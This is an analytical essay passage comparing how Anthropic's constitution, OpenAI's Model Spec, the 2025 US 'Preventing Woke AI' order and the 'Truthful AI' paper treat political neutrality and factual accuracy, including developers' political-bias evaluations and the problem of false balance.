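Operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build products on Claude, can change some of these defaults, but they cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A debate-practice service, for example, can turn off balanced perspectives. Its students could then get a speech arguing that the 2020 election was stolen, since everyone involved knows it is an exercise. A political campaign could not have Claude tell voters the same thing as fact.

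### OpenAI's Model Spec before and after October 2026

OpenAI's equivalent document, the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, has more specific rules. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. GPT-4o fell well short of that standard in the test with loaded questions about German parties.

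OpenAI says that when a subject has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones and divide its attention among them according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These criteria can conflict. If 30 percent of the public believes a claim that has no evidence behind it, weighting the two criteria equally would give the claim 15 percent of the answer. Counting only evidence would give it none, apart from a correction. OpenAI doesn't specify the weights. It also doesn't specify whose acceptance matters, which makes a large difference when experts and the public disagree.

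In another passage, OpenAI reduces this problem by instructing the model to answer plainly and avoid false neutrality when there is no "valid opposing perspective". But the model still has to decide which opposing perspectives are valid. It can't avoid that decision by refusing to discuss the subject, because OpenAI regards refusal on a polarizing topic as a kind of agenda.

The examples in the section on objectivity offer little help with that decision. They include dog adoption, affirmative action and whether tall people should play sports, and none is a factual question that the evidence leaves open. The closest is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer mentions extra revenue on one side and lower investment and capital flight on the other, but it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is for any of these effects, even though economists have studied them.

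On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that they want it. An angry question about a stolen election, for example, is not a request for a partisan answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the spec describes.

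Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and in practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. The 2025 examples on objectivity have the same weakness.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on what business customers can change. In OpenAI's 2025 Spec, objectivity and honesty are defaults that a customer can explicitly override. In one example, a customer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The Spec rules out uses that erode participation in civic processes, which might cover some lies about elections. Otherwise the model should follow the customer's instructions "without trying to police the truth". OpenAI restricts deception through its separate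 usage policies and can act against a customer's account, whereas Anthropic expects Claude itself to refuse to deceive users.

### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of prompts for measuring how closely models follow the Spec as a whole. Both companies have published separate tests of political bias.

Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Each pair approached the same subject from opposite political sides. Some asked for a persuasive essay, and others for a story, a joke or an evaluation of the evidence. A grading model then scored whether the two replies were equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

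| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The test also measured how often models refused to answer and how often their replies acknowledged opposing views. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views 46 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 35 percent. Anthropic first published 28 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected the figure eleven days later.

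Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models under test. Anthropic checked its grades by having other models grade a sample of the replies. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Sonnet's 92 percent of the time, and Opus 4.1's matched 94 percent of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. The GPT-5 result eases concern about favoritism because GPT-5 is a competitor's model.

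These agreement rates are less impressive than they look because most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. If each grader passed 90 percent of pairs, 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.56. Language models also tend to make the same errors.

Anthropic tested its own models with the instructions that Claude receives on its consumer website, which it had recently revised to encourage even-handed behavior. GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably change the scores, so they may explain some of Claude's lead over GPT-5, though Gemini got the highest score without them. The test also covered mostly American politics, gave every topic equal weight and assessed only one reply per conversation.

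OpenAI published an evaluation titled "Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs" in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for five faults: expressing personal political opinions, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's political anger, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

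OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people don't ask about politics. If 1 percent of replies concerned politics, fewer than 1 percent of those would have shown signs of bias.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company never defines bias and that the work has little to do with seeking truth. The first objection is a little harsh, because the five faults serve as a working definition. The second is fair, since a reply could avoid all five and still get the facts wrong. OpenAI's evaluation also left out web search, so it could not detect anything like the left-leaning citations that DeVerna and colleagues found.

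### Equal treatment and correct verdicts

Anthropic's test also cannot establish whether a verdict is correct. Suppose a tester chooses ten settled factual disputes and asks a model about each side's version, making 20 questions. A model that answers "experts disagree" every time treats both sides identically and gets nothing right. A second model gets all 20 right. If the evidence favors the left in seven disputes and the right in three, this second model rejects seven right-wing claims and three left-wing ones. A grader who wanted equally strong evidence in both replies would mark it down on every pair, because there is no equally strong evidence for the false version of a settled claim.

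Most of Anthropic's categories do not require a verdict from the model, and equal treatment is a reasonable standard for those. For example, students on opposite sides of a school debate should get equally good help. The scores are therefore decent evidence of how fairly the models help people argue, but weak evidence of how they would judge a disputed fact. To measure both, a tester would need to include claims with agreed answers alongside the pairs of opposing requests, and report accuracy separately.

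The same conflict between neutrality and accuracy can arise during training. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for replies that fit a set of written traits. Under one trait, a reader should be able to "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model could fail that standard by answering accurately about climate change, if readers associate the accurate answer with liberals. A second trait has Claude avoid strong partisan stances on issues where "I believe reasonable people can disagree", leaving Claude to decide which issues those are. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

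### What the US government requires of its suppliers

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires nonpartisan models that do not manipulate answers in favor of dogmas; the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

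The order's complaints about existing models mix facts and values. One is that an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is a factual error. Another is that a model said nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgment. OpenAI's 2025 Spec contains almost the same case. If a user demands a yes or no, the Spec directs the model to answer that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay.

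The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance on December 11, 2025 that relies mainly on documentation. Agencies should obtain a vendor's acceptable-use rules, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can also ask for more, such as bias evaluation results. The guidance contains no list of correct answers or test of factual verdicts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. If they met that deadline, the two principles should have been routine terms in new contracts by late 2026.

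The principles can conflict when an accurate answer favors one party. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, reward models trained only on facts still preferred left-leaning statements. Nobody has shown that this effect extends to a chatbot's verdicts, but if it did, training a model to be accurate could make it less neutral. The order's ban on partisan judgments might not apply, because it covers only those that developers build in intentionally.

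A single answer could also cause conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks where Covid-19 came from, and the model replies that the published evidence favors animal spillover but cannot rule out a laboratory accident. That answer acknowledges uncertainty, as the first principle requires. But the White House describes a laboratory leak as the true origin, so an official who accepts that account could regard the answer as untruthful or politically slanted.

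The agency that bought the model decides whether the vendor has complied, and the order does not create an independent body to settle such a disagreement. If the vendor fails to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. A vendor could challenge that decision through the usual procedures for contract disputes, but few would want to do so over one answer about a virus.

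A ruling of this kind may be rare, since the guidance asks for documents and doesn't tell officials to grade individual answers. The order also covers only federal purchases. But developers often sell much the same model to the government and the public, so a developer with large federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers officials dislike. That incentive would remain under an administration with the opposite politics.

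### Outside judges of AI statements

"Truthful AI" (2021), by Owain Evans and seven co-authors, considers who should judge AI statements. It distinguishes honesty, which means stating what the model believes, from truthfulness, which means avoiding stating falsehoods. The distinction is useful for regulation because outsiders can check a statement against the evidence more easily than they can establish what a model believes.

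"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that models avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. Institutions would evaluate a model before its release and judge complaints about its statements afterwards. The paper also suggests that the standards could become stricter as models improve.

This standard suits open questions better than a true-or-false test because a judge can apply it without knowing the answer. In the 2024 survey, experts gave a laboratory origin of Covid-19 an average probability of 21 percent. On that estimate, a model that flatly denied a laboratory accident would have a 21 percent chance of being wrong, and a model that flatly asserted one would have a 79 percent chance. If the highest acceptable risk were 5 percent, both statements would be negligent, but a model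 would meet the standard if it said that the evidence favors an animal origin and that a laboratory accident remains possible.

Someone still has to supply the 21 percent and 5 percent figures. Evans and co-authors warn that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate truthfulness, leading to censorship and propaganda. A captured body could be worse than a biased chatbot, because its errors would spread to every company under its authority.

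Even a well-meaning body could make a serious mistake. If one had existed in February 2021 and relied on the health authorities, it might have ruled it negligent to call a laboratory accident plausible. It would have needed a way to hear dissenting scientists, publish its reasons and reverse itself quickly. Dividing the work among several bodies would make capture harder, but they might then disagree about the claims people wanted them to settle.

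The US order differs from this proposal because the government is acting as a customer and has not set up a general body to judge what is true. But the order does give elected officials influence over what counts as a truthful model, which is close to what Evans and co-authors feared.

### Two claims under each document

The documents look quite similar when applied to one unresolved claim and one that is settled but politically disputed.

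| Document | "Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident" | "The 2020 election was stolen" | What the model or its judge must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Give several perspectives, with confidence that matches the evidence | Say that it is false | Is an empirical consensus lacking? |
| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Describe the main views in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Answer plainly | Is there a valid opposing perspective? |
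| US order of 2025 | Acknowledge the uncertainty | Answer truthfully | Is reliable information incomplete or contradictory? |
| "Truthful AI" | Avoid a confident claim either way | Do not assert it | Is the statement too likely to be false? |

The middle columns are correct only for someone who already knows that the first question is open and the second is closed. A person who believes the election was stolen could read the first three documents differently, because Americans disagree about the result, millions of them accept the claim, and its supporters can cite sworn statements that contradict the official account. Court rulings and certified results counter those statements, but this evidence about the election does not come from the wording of any of the documents.

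A developer could remove some of this discretion by publishing a list of settled claims. Users would then know what to expect, and critics could challenge particular entries. Facebook's February 2021 list had those advantages, but the company had to withdraw its entry on the origin of COVID-19 within four months. A list also can't cover rumors that began after its last update.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but concedes that rules are more transparent and predictable and make violations easier to identify. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish a few dozen worked examples, including open questions, each with the model's intended answer and the date it was last reviewed. Outsiders could then see which questions a developer treats as settled and notice when that changes.

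### False balance

A model that treats a settled question as open creates false balance, a problem journalism had long before chatbots. In "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied a sample of articles about global warming published in four major American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, although scientists were much less divided.

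A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat an open question as settled. Comparing the expected costs, as a platform does when it decides whether to flag a claim, gives a similar threshold. If q is the probability that the question is really open, C_B the cost of false balance and C_S the cost of wrongly treating the question as settled, the model should present the question as open when

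q > C_B / (C_B + C_S).

If wrongly closing a question does three times as much harm as false balance, the threshold is 0.25, and the model should present some probably settled questions as open. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold is 0.75. Neither developer says how large these harms are, and they vary by subject. False balance about a polling date can lead someone to miss a vote, while false certainty about the origin of a virus can discourage an investigation.

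A chatbot can avoid much of this dilemma because, unlike a classifier with two categories, it can describe how strong the evidence is. Adding a count of the experts on each side may not be enough to convey that strength, however. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, some people saw only a count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Others saw the same count along with a comment from one expert on each side. The second group was worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

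If chatbot replies have the same effect, a model that adds "most experts disagree" after two equally long paragraphs will still leave many readers with the wrong impression. The approval study used the equal-length format for its balanced answers, and it works well for questions about values. For a factual question, the model should begin with the overall state of the evidence and give a minority view only as much space as its evidence justifies.

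For the Covid-19 question, such an answer would first say that an animal origin is more likely but a laboratory accident remains possible, then explain the main evidence for each. For the election, it would first say that the claim is false, then explain what courts and officials found when they examined the main allegations. It would not present the two sides as equally well supported, even to a user who believes the claim.
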